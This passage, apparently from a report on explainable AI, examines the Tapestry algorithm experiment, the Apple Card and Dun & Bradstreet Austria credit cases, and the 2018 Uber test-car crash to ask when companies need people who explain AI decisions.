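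*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* gives opacity more weight. It argues that insurers still struggle to quantify AI risk, and compares them with firms that covered subprime mortgage derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis without being able to assess what was in them. The comparison is plausible, because an underwriter who could see how a system fails could price the risk better. But much of the difficulty may come from a shortage of past claims, which would also be a problem for a fully transparent new technology. An exclusion that covers AI in any form also applies to systems that are easy to explain.

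### A retailer's test of two algorithms

A field experiment at Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, came closer to isolating the effect of opacity than surveys and insurance filings, which do not vary it. Tapestry's product allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how allocators used an interpretable algorithm and an uninterpretable one. The allocators were not executives and did not decide whether Tapestry should adopt AI.

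In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown describes an experiment in which allocators made half of their decisions with recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose, with invented weights, that this algorithm multiplies last week's sales by 0.5, sales from two weeks ago by 0.3 and sales from three weeks ago by 0.2. If a store sold 12 handbags last week and 6 in each of the two weeks before, the forecast is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 9. An allocator can redo the sum and see that last week's sales account for two-thirds of the forecast.

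For the other half of the decisions, a machine-learning model made recommendations using 16 weeks of sales along with promotions, holidays and other information. Because the model had learned its patterns from the data, allocators could not trace a recommendation back through a few multiplications. Both algorithms' recommendations conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements.

The allocators accepted more of the opaque model's advice, which also led to better results. Where the two models performed similarly, overruling the interpretable one caused more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much money the allocators' distrust cost.

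To find out why this happened, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting recommendations because they overestimated their own understanding of complex processes. In the handbag example, an allocator who sees a forecast of 9 might recall a busy weekend, decide that last week's 12 sales were a fluke, and send 6. That story may be true, but demand may also have risen permanently. The interpretable algorithm gave allocators material for such stories, and according to the interviews they often made up stories and acted on them.

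The allocators could not do this with the opaque model, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure what to do often take guidance from others who seem to know more, and the allocators trusted people with the same knowledge and experience as their own. The effect appeared where the allocators perceived a lot of uncertainty.

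The experiment did not test opacity alone. The opaque model came with the endorsement of colleagues, and Brown quotes the researchers as attributing its acceptance to that combination. It also used more information, including promotions and holidays, which gave allocators who knew this a sensible reason to defer to it. To separate these influences, a company would have to give two groups the same recommendations and show only one group how the model works, with colleagues equally involved in both. The Tapestry result does refute the simple rule that people trust a system more when they can see how it works, but it does not show how staff would react to an opaque model that came from an outside vendor without the involvement of anyone they knew.

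### When reasons make advice easier to reject

Li and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how even a rational manager might follow an opaque AI more often than a transparent one. They distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In an attention difference, the AI uses information that the manager overlooked. In a comprehension difference, the manager and the AI interpret the same facts differently. A manager usually gives way when shown an oversight, but to give way on an interpretation, the manager has to concede that the AI has better judgement.

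Suppose a manager wants to reject a job candidate and the AI recommends hiring. If she knew that the AI had spotted a qualification she had missed, she would put the chance that it was right at 90%. If she knew that it had merely taken a more lenient view of a gap in the candidate's career, she would put the chance at 40%. She follows the AI if she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. With an interpretable AI, she accepts the first kind of advice and rejects the second. With an opaque AI, she can't tell which kind she is looking at, so she has to take the average:

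½ × 90% + ½ × 40% = 65%

She therefore follows the opaque AI every time. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect because the more persuasive kind of disagreement makes up for the less persuasive kind.

In this example, however, her decisions get worse. If her estimates are sound, she is right 65% of the time with the opaque AI. With the interpretable one, she is right in 90% of the cases where she follows its advice and 60% of those where she rejects it, or 75% overall. A company that judged its AI by how often employees accepted the advice would pick the worse option.

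Li and colleagues find that opacity can improve decisions when managers care about their reputations. Highly skilled managers rely on their own judgement, and less skilled ones imitate them by ignoring the AI, even when it is right. Skilled managers follow an opaque AI more often, so following it no longer looks like a sign of weakness and the others can do it too. Opacity can also make a manager more willing to gather more evidence, because she cannot settle a disagreement with the AI by inspecting what it relied on.

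None of this rests on data from companies, but it helps interpret the retailer's losses. If the two algorithms were otherwise equal, seeing how one of them worked should not have hurt the results of allocators who cared only about sales and knew the limits of their own understanding, unless it made them check less carefully. Either the allocators misjudged their understanding, as DeStefano and colleagues believe, or they were also trying to look competent. The interviews support the first explanation, but people rarely tell an interviewer that they rejected good advice to protect their standing.

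The Tapestry result does not mean that staff should generally follow an algorithm's recommendations. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. In two large field experiments on pricing, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that human interventions could reduce a firm's profits, but their quality varied greatly. Interventions that the researchers could predict would perform poorly were the most likely to do harm, so a firm might restrict these and allow the rest.

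*Algorithm Augmented Work* argues that experienced workers are better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes but also more averse to its accurate advice, so people with moderate experience should do best with it. If this holds for managers, the most senior executives might be among the quickest to reject a system's good advice. Being able to inspect the system would then give them more reasons to reject that advice.

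### From opacity to distrust

People accept a great deal of opacity in each other, although the argument for explainers assumes that opacity causes distrust. Bonezzi (2022) points out that a human decision-maker is often as opaque as the algorithm that replaces him. People worry less about the human because they assume he decides the way they would, and so wrongly believe they understand him. On this account, executives distrust AI systems partly because the systems feel unfamiliar. An explainer could make a system feel familiar by telling a convincing story about it, whether or not the story was true.

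Research on algorithm aversion suggests another cause of distrust. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines the term as people's conscious or unconscious reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations. According to Worldcrunch, the marketing researcher Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularised it. In their experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. This reaction does not require opacity, since people can see a simple scorecard make mistakes as easily as a neural network.

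Aversion to algorithms is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasts and numerical estimates about an image. Participants trusted the algorithm without needing an explanation, but they had no reputation or budget at stake, so an executive might well behave differently.

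If people lose trust mainly because they have seen a mistake, the case for hiring a forensics analyst is stronger than for the other explainer jobs. A company may discard a system after seeing it fail, even if the fault is easy to correct. An analyst who found the cause could give the company a reason to repair the system instead. An explanation offered before anything had gone wrong might solve a problem that executives don't have.

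### From distrust to a demand for explainers

Any unease about opacity has not stopped many companies from adopting AI systems that are very hard to explain. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. BCG (2025) surveyed 1,803 top executives and found that one company in three planned to allocate more than $25 million to AI that year.

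A company can adopt a system and still distrust it, just as people use airlines and banks they don't trust because the alternatives are worse. An Accenture brochure mentions the danger of being left behind by competitors, and reports that only 11% of risk managers felt fully able to assess the risks of adopting AI across an organisation. Many executives in the Harris poll seem to have been in a similar position, worrying about unexplainable decisions while their companies took AI's suggestions very seriously.

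The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the argument for explainers. If executives will use an opaque system despite distrusting it, they can also manage without someone to explain it. The forecast depends on whether they want explanations enough to ask for them and pay for them.

An experiment by the economist Alex Chan casts doubt on this. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

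Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since an officer who has not seen the explanation can collect the bonus without knowingly discriminating. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which supports this reading. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate, so people may also turn down explanations because they don't see their use. The participants were only playing the part of loan officers, but real executives also receive bonuses, which could give them a similar motive. Harvard D3, discussing Chan's study, raises the possibility that organisations will offer explanation features but leave them unused.

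Companies that do want explanations have other ways to get them. The credit agency Equifax used to have a neural network that Vickey Chang, its vice president for data and analytics, regarded as a black box. She told MIT SMR Connections that Equifax replaced it with its own machine-learning model, which gives the reasons for each recommendation and performs better. Equifax has patented the technology and sells scoring tools to lenders, so it has an interest in making this claim. If the claim is right, Equifax solved the problem by changing the model, much as Rudin recommends. Telenor limited what its opaque models were allowed to do. Other companies buy software, and MIT Sloan Management Review cites a forecast that the market for explainability will reach $16.2 billion by 2028. It attributes the new products to legal requirements in the European Union and South Korea and doesn't mention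 executives' unease.

The 2020 survey by MIT SMR Connections also suggests that companies that use AI widely are more likely to be able to explain its decisions. Among companies that had implemented AI broadly, 55% could explain its decisions to people inside the company, compared with 20% of all respondents. For explaining them to outsiders such as customers, the figures were 42% and 15%. Perhaps these companies needed explanations before they could expand their use of AI, or perhaps they were larger and had the staff to provide them.

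Sun Life trains its developers to test for bias, has a team of experts evaluate every model after testing, and has another team for critical models, such as those that affect its financial results. Monteiro gave regulators as the reason, saying "we can't afford not to do this", and did not mention executives who were uneasy about black boxes.

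## Refused credit: the Apple Card inquiry and the Austrian credit-score ruling

Sun Life explains its models because regulators ask it to. Lenders face similar pressure, and also hear from customers who want to know why they got less credit than they expected. When Apple Card holders asked in 2019, the staff who took their calls could not explain the decisions, although the bank later explained them to its regulator. In Austria, a woman spent years in court trying to learn why a phone company had turned her down.

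### The Apple Card complaints

In August 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that people could apply for on their iPhones. Advertisements said it was "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of what spouses earn as joint property. A customer service agent could not explain the difference or the algorithm. Hansson blamed sex discrimination and suggested that the bank was using a black box.

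Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, although they had no separate accounts or assets. PaymentsJournal quotes him adding that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. New York's financial regulator, which supervises the bank, opened an investigation.

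### How the regulator tested for discrimination

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of unlawful discrimination. In disparate treatment, a lender deliberately uses sex or another forbidden characteristic. In disparate impact, a lender applies a rule that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. Investigators looked for disparate treatment by reading several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies and interviewing witnesses and complainants. They found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no sign that the bank intentionally judged women and men by different standards.

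To look for disparate impact, the Department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It used regression, a standard technique that estimates how much one factor contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. In an invented example, men receive an average limit of $5,000 and women $4,000. The analyst compares men and women with the same income, debts and credit score. If the gap disappears, those factors account for it. If women still receive $500 less, sex, or something associated with it, is affecting the limits. The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and concluded that the data did not show a violation of fair-lending law.

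This finding could be true even if women received lower limits on average. The Department did not publish the average limits, the factors it held constant or the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders cannot check the analysis. The choice of factors matters because some reflect earlier discrimination. If women have shorter credit histories because banks once lent mainly to their husbands, an analyst who compares only people with equal histories will not see that disadvantage. The Department warned more generally that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality.

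### Why spouses received different limits

The Department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had sent the Department a discrimination complaint. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, income, debts, missed payments and the share of available credit already in use. None of these factors was unlawful, and the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy.

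Spouses with joint bank accounts typically had different credit scores, although many complainants believed that sharing finances entitled both spouses to the same terms. In some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one. Lenders treat a long and varied record of repayment as evidence that someone will repay, so a person who has relied on a partner's accounts can look inexperienced. Other card companies often let a customer add a partner to an account without assessing the partner's credit. Apple Card did not allow this, so each spouse had to apply separately and they could compare the results.

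These findings only partly answer the charge that the algorithm was a black box. The Department did not describe how the bank identified the factors it listed for each decision, so outsiders cannot judge whether the lists were accurate. It also did not explain why the bank raised two women's limits to match their husbands' when it reconsidered them. If the couples' credit records justified the original difference in limits, the bank may have been responding to bad publicity.

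### Reasons for the regulator but not for the customer

The Department was more critical of how Goldman Sachs treated people who asked questions. It noted that federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not the size of the limit they grant, so a woman given a surprisingly low limit had no right under that law to know why. The Department thought the bank could have prevented much of the confusion by telling customers more and letting them appeal sooner. The bank had been under pressure to launch the card by a set date, and it seemed unprepared for its complex model to surprise people.

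Goldman Sachs evidently employed people who could find reasons that satisfied a regulator, but the agent who spoke to Hansson did not have those reasons. This supports the 2017 forecast that companies would need explainers, but not the idea that they would mainly need forensics analysts. The bank might have avoided most of the trouble by giving its call centre a short list of the factors behind each customer's credit decision.

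In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme for people whom the bank had refused. Invited applicants received step-by-step instructions, such as paying every bill on time or reducing their card debt, and got a card if they completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them. Nobody compared participants with similar people outside the programme, so it is unclear how many would have qualified anyway. The programme offered nothing to cardholders with low limits, whose complaints had started the inquiry.

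### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the courts call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the credit-assessment company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

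Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the score came about. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it considered that the company had met its obligation, even though the company had given CK nothing new since the judgment.

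CK sued the city, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. According to the expert, this included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

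The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" was a simple explanation, but there were clear signs that it did not describe what had happened.

In 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court, which first had to settle a related question about another credit agency, SCHUFA. In 2023 the judges ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when, as Arthur Cox puts it, the other party "draws strongly" on the score. In those cases, they rejected the argument that the agency only supplies a number and someone else makes the decision.

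### What the Court of Justice required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read these words as a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, even if the calculation is complex.

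The word "actually" mattered most for CK because it meant that, if the phone operator had received a different assessment from the one described to her, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the assessment the operator received.

The Court also held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. It reasoned that the GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A bank that sent a refused applicant the million weights of a neural network would disclose the whole calculation without explaining the refusal. Since the Court objected to complex formulas, a company might well meet the duty by sending a short scorecard with a few sentences on how to read it.

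For credit assessments like this one, the judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had recommended such statements, called counterfactual explanations, as a way to inform people without opening the black box. The Court treated them as one acceptable form of explanation but did not require them.

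Austrian law generally denied people access to information when disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company may at first withhold the disputed information from the applicant, but must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

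CK may therefore have to rely on a judge to check an explanation she cannot check herself. The judge would then need someone who can compare the explanation with the model, and the Vienna court had already needed an expert to say what to ask for. With the ruling, her case went back to Vienna, more than five years after the decision she was trying to enforce.

### Two true explanations of one refusal

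A reason for refusal and a counterfactual explanation can give an applicant very different advice, even when the model is simple and both are accurate. Suppose a lender calculates a score from two facts:

Score = 400 + 30 × years of credit history (10 at most) − 2 × percentage of available credit in use

The lender approves anyone with at least 500 points. An applicant with five years of history uses 60% of her available credit, so she scores 400 + 150 − 120 = 430 and the lender refuses her.

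The best possible score is 700, for ten years of history and no credit in use. Compared with that, she loses 150 points for her short history and 120 for her use of credit, so history is the main reason for her score. But she could get approved by reducing her use of credit to 25%, which would bring her score to exactly 500. If her cards have a combined limit of $10,000, that means paying off $3,500. If she relied on history alone, she would have to wait another two years and four months.

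An applicant who hears only that her history is too short may give up for two years when she could have qualified within weeks. The counterfactual explanation is more useful to her if she has the $3,500. If she doesn't, she might prefer to know that one more year of history and credit use of 40% would also be enough. A refusal usually has many counterfactual explanations, and the lender chooses which to mention. None of them guarantees approval, because the lender may change its formula before she applies again.

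The main reason is more useful if she wants to contest the decision. Suppose she has in fact had credit for nine years, but the credit agency has lost some of her records. If the lender names her credit history as the reason, she knows which entry to check, and correcting it brings her score to 550. If the lender only tells her to pay off her cards, she may do so and never discover the error. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing.

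### How American lenders choose the reasons

American law follows the first approach. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give refused consumers the principal reasons or tell them they have a right to receive them. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, includes *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the notice can simply give "length of residence" as a reason. The lender also does not have to list a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

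In the example, a lender could lawfully write only "length of credit history" and "proportion of credit in use". The applicant would not learn that 25% was the figure to aim for. Such a notice would probably not satisfy the European court, because it does not describe how the lender used her data.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. It can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The two averages can lead to different reasons. Suppose that applicants overall average eight years of credit history and 50% credit use, while those who only just pass average six years and 40%.

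| Comparison | Points lost on history | Points lost on credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 150 | 120 | History |
| Average applicant | 90 | 20 | History |
| Applicants who barely pass | 30 | 40 | Credit use |

Users of SHAP have the same difficulty when they choose a baseline. It would do little harm here, because a lender with only two factors can list both. If a model has 30 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of method can determine which factors the applicant learns about. The comparison with people who barely pass seems better for an applicant who wants to reapply, because she needs to resemble them, but the CFPB leaves the choice to the lender.

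### American law in late 2026

The CFPB used to give lenders more guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that base decisions on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022), the agency insisted that lenders give precise reasons even when a model was too opaque for them to identify those reasons. A year later, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately explain the refusal.

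CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so the agency no longer tells lenders that complexity is no defence. The regulation and the official commentary remain, and the commentary contains no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone still cannot write an accurate notice.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important one removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July. If the Apple Card complaints arose today, a regulator enforcing only Regulation B could still act on deliberate discrimination, but not on a neutral rule with unequal results, which the New York regression was designed to detect. New York separately prohibits discrimination in lending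 under state law.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the change in federal court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that the two sides will file written arguments until January 2027. Until at least then, the federal regulation still gives applicants a right to reasons but no longer covers unintended patterns of discrimination. An applicant can seldom detect such a pattern from her own notice, so the loss of the wider test matters even to people who receive accurate reasons.

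Banking regulators also revised their advice on how banks should manage the risk of faulty models, including testing by model validators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It wrote the guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance replaces the agencies' main document from 2011, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models at the same time. The new guidance covers statistical models but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It sets no enforceable standards and gives refused applicants no rights.

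### European law in late 2026

In the EU, a refused applicant's main tool is the GDPR right that CK won. The Court interpreted the regulation as it stood in February 2025, and later that year the European Commission proposed rewording the article on automated decisions. The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank can argue that it does not apply if a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence before refusing someone.

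Article 86 of the AI Act should narrow this gap. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them, and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the right applies even when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it would supplement the GDPR.

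It is less clear when the right under Article 86 begins to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those obligations, so a refused applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems has little practical effect while the rules for those systems are postponed. Applicants can safely rely on Article 86 only from December 2027.

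### Rudin's case for doing without the explainer

Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using black boxes for such decisions. In the 2019 journal version of her paper, she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because it would then amount to the same model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin also denies that an interpretable model must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables such as income and missed payments, and analysts have prepared them well, she expects complex methods to be little more accurate than simple ones.

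Rudin's credit-scoring evidence comes from a 2018 contest held by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores. FICO gave teams data on about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes and asked them to build a black box that predicted repayment and then explain it. Her team at Duke University built an interpretable model instead. It sorted the variables into small groups, gave each group its own short scorecard, and combined the results into a final score. The most accurate black boxes the team tried beat it by less than one percentage point, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

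This is one dataset of modest size, and a lender with millions of records might find a bigger gap. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several methods that combine many models predicted default better than logistic regression, the standard technique behind scorecards. Even a small improvement can be worth a lot. If a better model prevents one default in every 200 loans, a lender that makes a million loans of $5,000 avoids 5,000 defaults on loans worth $25 million. But the 2015 comparison does not refute Rudin, because other interpretable methods can do better than logistic regression. Equifax claims that it gained accuracy when it replaced its black box.

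More data does not always improve predictions either. For a few months, Goldman Sachs let some applicants it would otherwise have refused share their history of buying Apple devices. The New York State Department of Financial Services reports that the bank ended the experiment after concluding that this information did not make its credit decisions more accurate.

Another reply to Rudin is that an interpretable model does not help applicants if its owner keeps it secret. CK could easily have understood an equally weighted score, but Dun & Bradstreet invoked a trade secret. Lenders have reasons not to publish their models, since competitors could copy them and applicants could learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If the model stays secret, an applicant still needs the Court of Justice's procedure, in which a judge examines information withheld from the applicant.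 An interpretable model does make the judge's task much easier, because an expert can compare the explanation with a scorecard in an afternoon.

Lenders still need people to explain decisions, even when their models are interpretable. The lender in the worked example uses a two-variable model that anyone can follow, but someone still has to decide whether to tell the applicant about her history, her use of credit or both. Hansson's wife might have understood a scorecard and still needed someone to tell her which of her records had produced the low figure. A scorecard that rewards long credit histories can also discriminate against women, just as a neural network can, though a regulator would find it easier to see where the disadvantage arose.

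For credit, however, Rudin's argument is stronger. The decisions use a few dozen meaningful variables, even the best evidence that black boxes are much more accurate is thin, and both US and EU law require reasons that describe what the lender did. A bank with a black box has to approximate those reasons with tools such as LIME and SHAP, and may be unable to show that the approximation is right. If the bank uses a scorecard instead, the employee who answers the phone can see it on screen and, without training in statistics, tell the applicant that her short credit history lost her the most points and that paying off $3,500 would get her the loan.

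## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: finding causes from recorded data

A lender can replace a black box with a scorecard, but nobody has built a comparably simple replacement for the software that drives a car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Daugherty cited this crash as a reason for companies to employ explainers, but the investigators who explained it worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the public body that investigates American transport accidents. They found out why the car did not stop, and they did so without explaining the inside of any neural network.

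Uber had added its own sensors and computers to the car, a Volvo SUV. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, when Herzberg began to cross from the left, away from any crosswalk.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

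NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software recorded about Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
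| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, in its way | Registers an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, in its way | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

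Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg early enough. The problem was that the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensors place someone 10 feet from the kerb and, a second later, 15 feet from it. A program that keeps both positions can calculate that she is walking at 5 feet per second and will be 35 feet out, in the car's lane, four seconds later. If the classification changes between the two readings, the program has only the second position, which isn't enough to calculate her speed.

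This explains the pattern in the table. After most changes in classification, the software treated Herzberg as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, parallel to the car. It could use a pedestrian's movement to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

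### Why the car did not brake at once

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a very sudden change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

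After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm, began to slow the car gently, and left any further action to the operator. The design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency, and would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the maximum permitted braking. With full braking from that moment, the car would still have hit her, but at under 20 mph. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and let the braking build up four times as fast.

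The first public account was simpler. METRO Magazine, citing the Board's preliminary findings, reported that according to Uber the car could not perform emergency braking under computer control and the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected both points. An engineer with only the first account would not have known about the one-second wait or the rule against braking to soften an impact, the two things that needed to change.

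### What the logs could not answer

According to the NTSB's published *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of the recorded events and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The investigators built their timeline from these and compared it with Uber's account of the design. People at Uber had chosen the rules about earlier positions and braking, so the rules could be stated in a sentence. This made it possible to explain the car's behaviour almost completely from 1.2 seconds before impact onwards.

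The investigators could not explain why the classification kept changing, because the log contains each classification and its time, but no reasons. The final report says at one point that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, but this doesn't follow from the rest of the report. The missing allowance explains why the software would not have predicted that a pedestrian would cross there, but not why it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. The bicycle at her side, the darkness, or a shortage of similar cases in the training data may have caused those errors.

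Investigators could have tested some of these ideas by running the same software on altered sensor data, for example with the bicycle removed. The Board reports no such test. Uber ran the recorded crash data through a September 2018 version of its software and told the Board that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. But that version contained several changes, so the result can't show which ones mattered. The Board also had to rely on Uber's own report of the result.

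The Board did not need to know why the classifier made its error, because it was looking for ways to prevent the next crash. It reasoned that any such system will sometimes misidentify objects, so the developer should add safeguards. An explanation might have helped Uber correct that one error, but a program that keeps an object's earlier positions can tolerate many errors of the same kind, including ones nobody has explained. Finding out how often the classifier failed to recognise people pushing bicycles would still require studying the classifier itself.

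### The layers of cause

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The Board covered the design choices separately, in its detailed findings.

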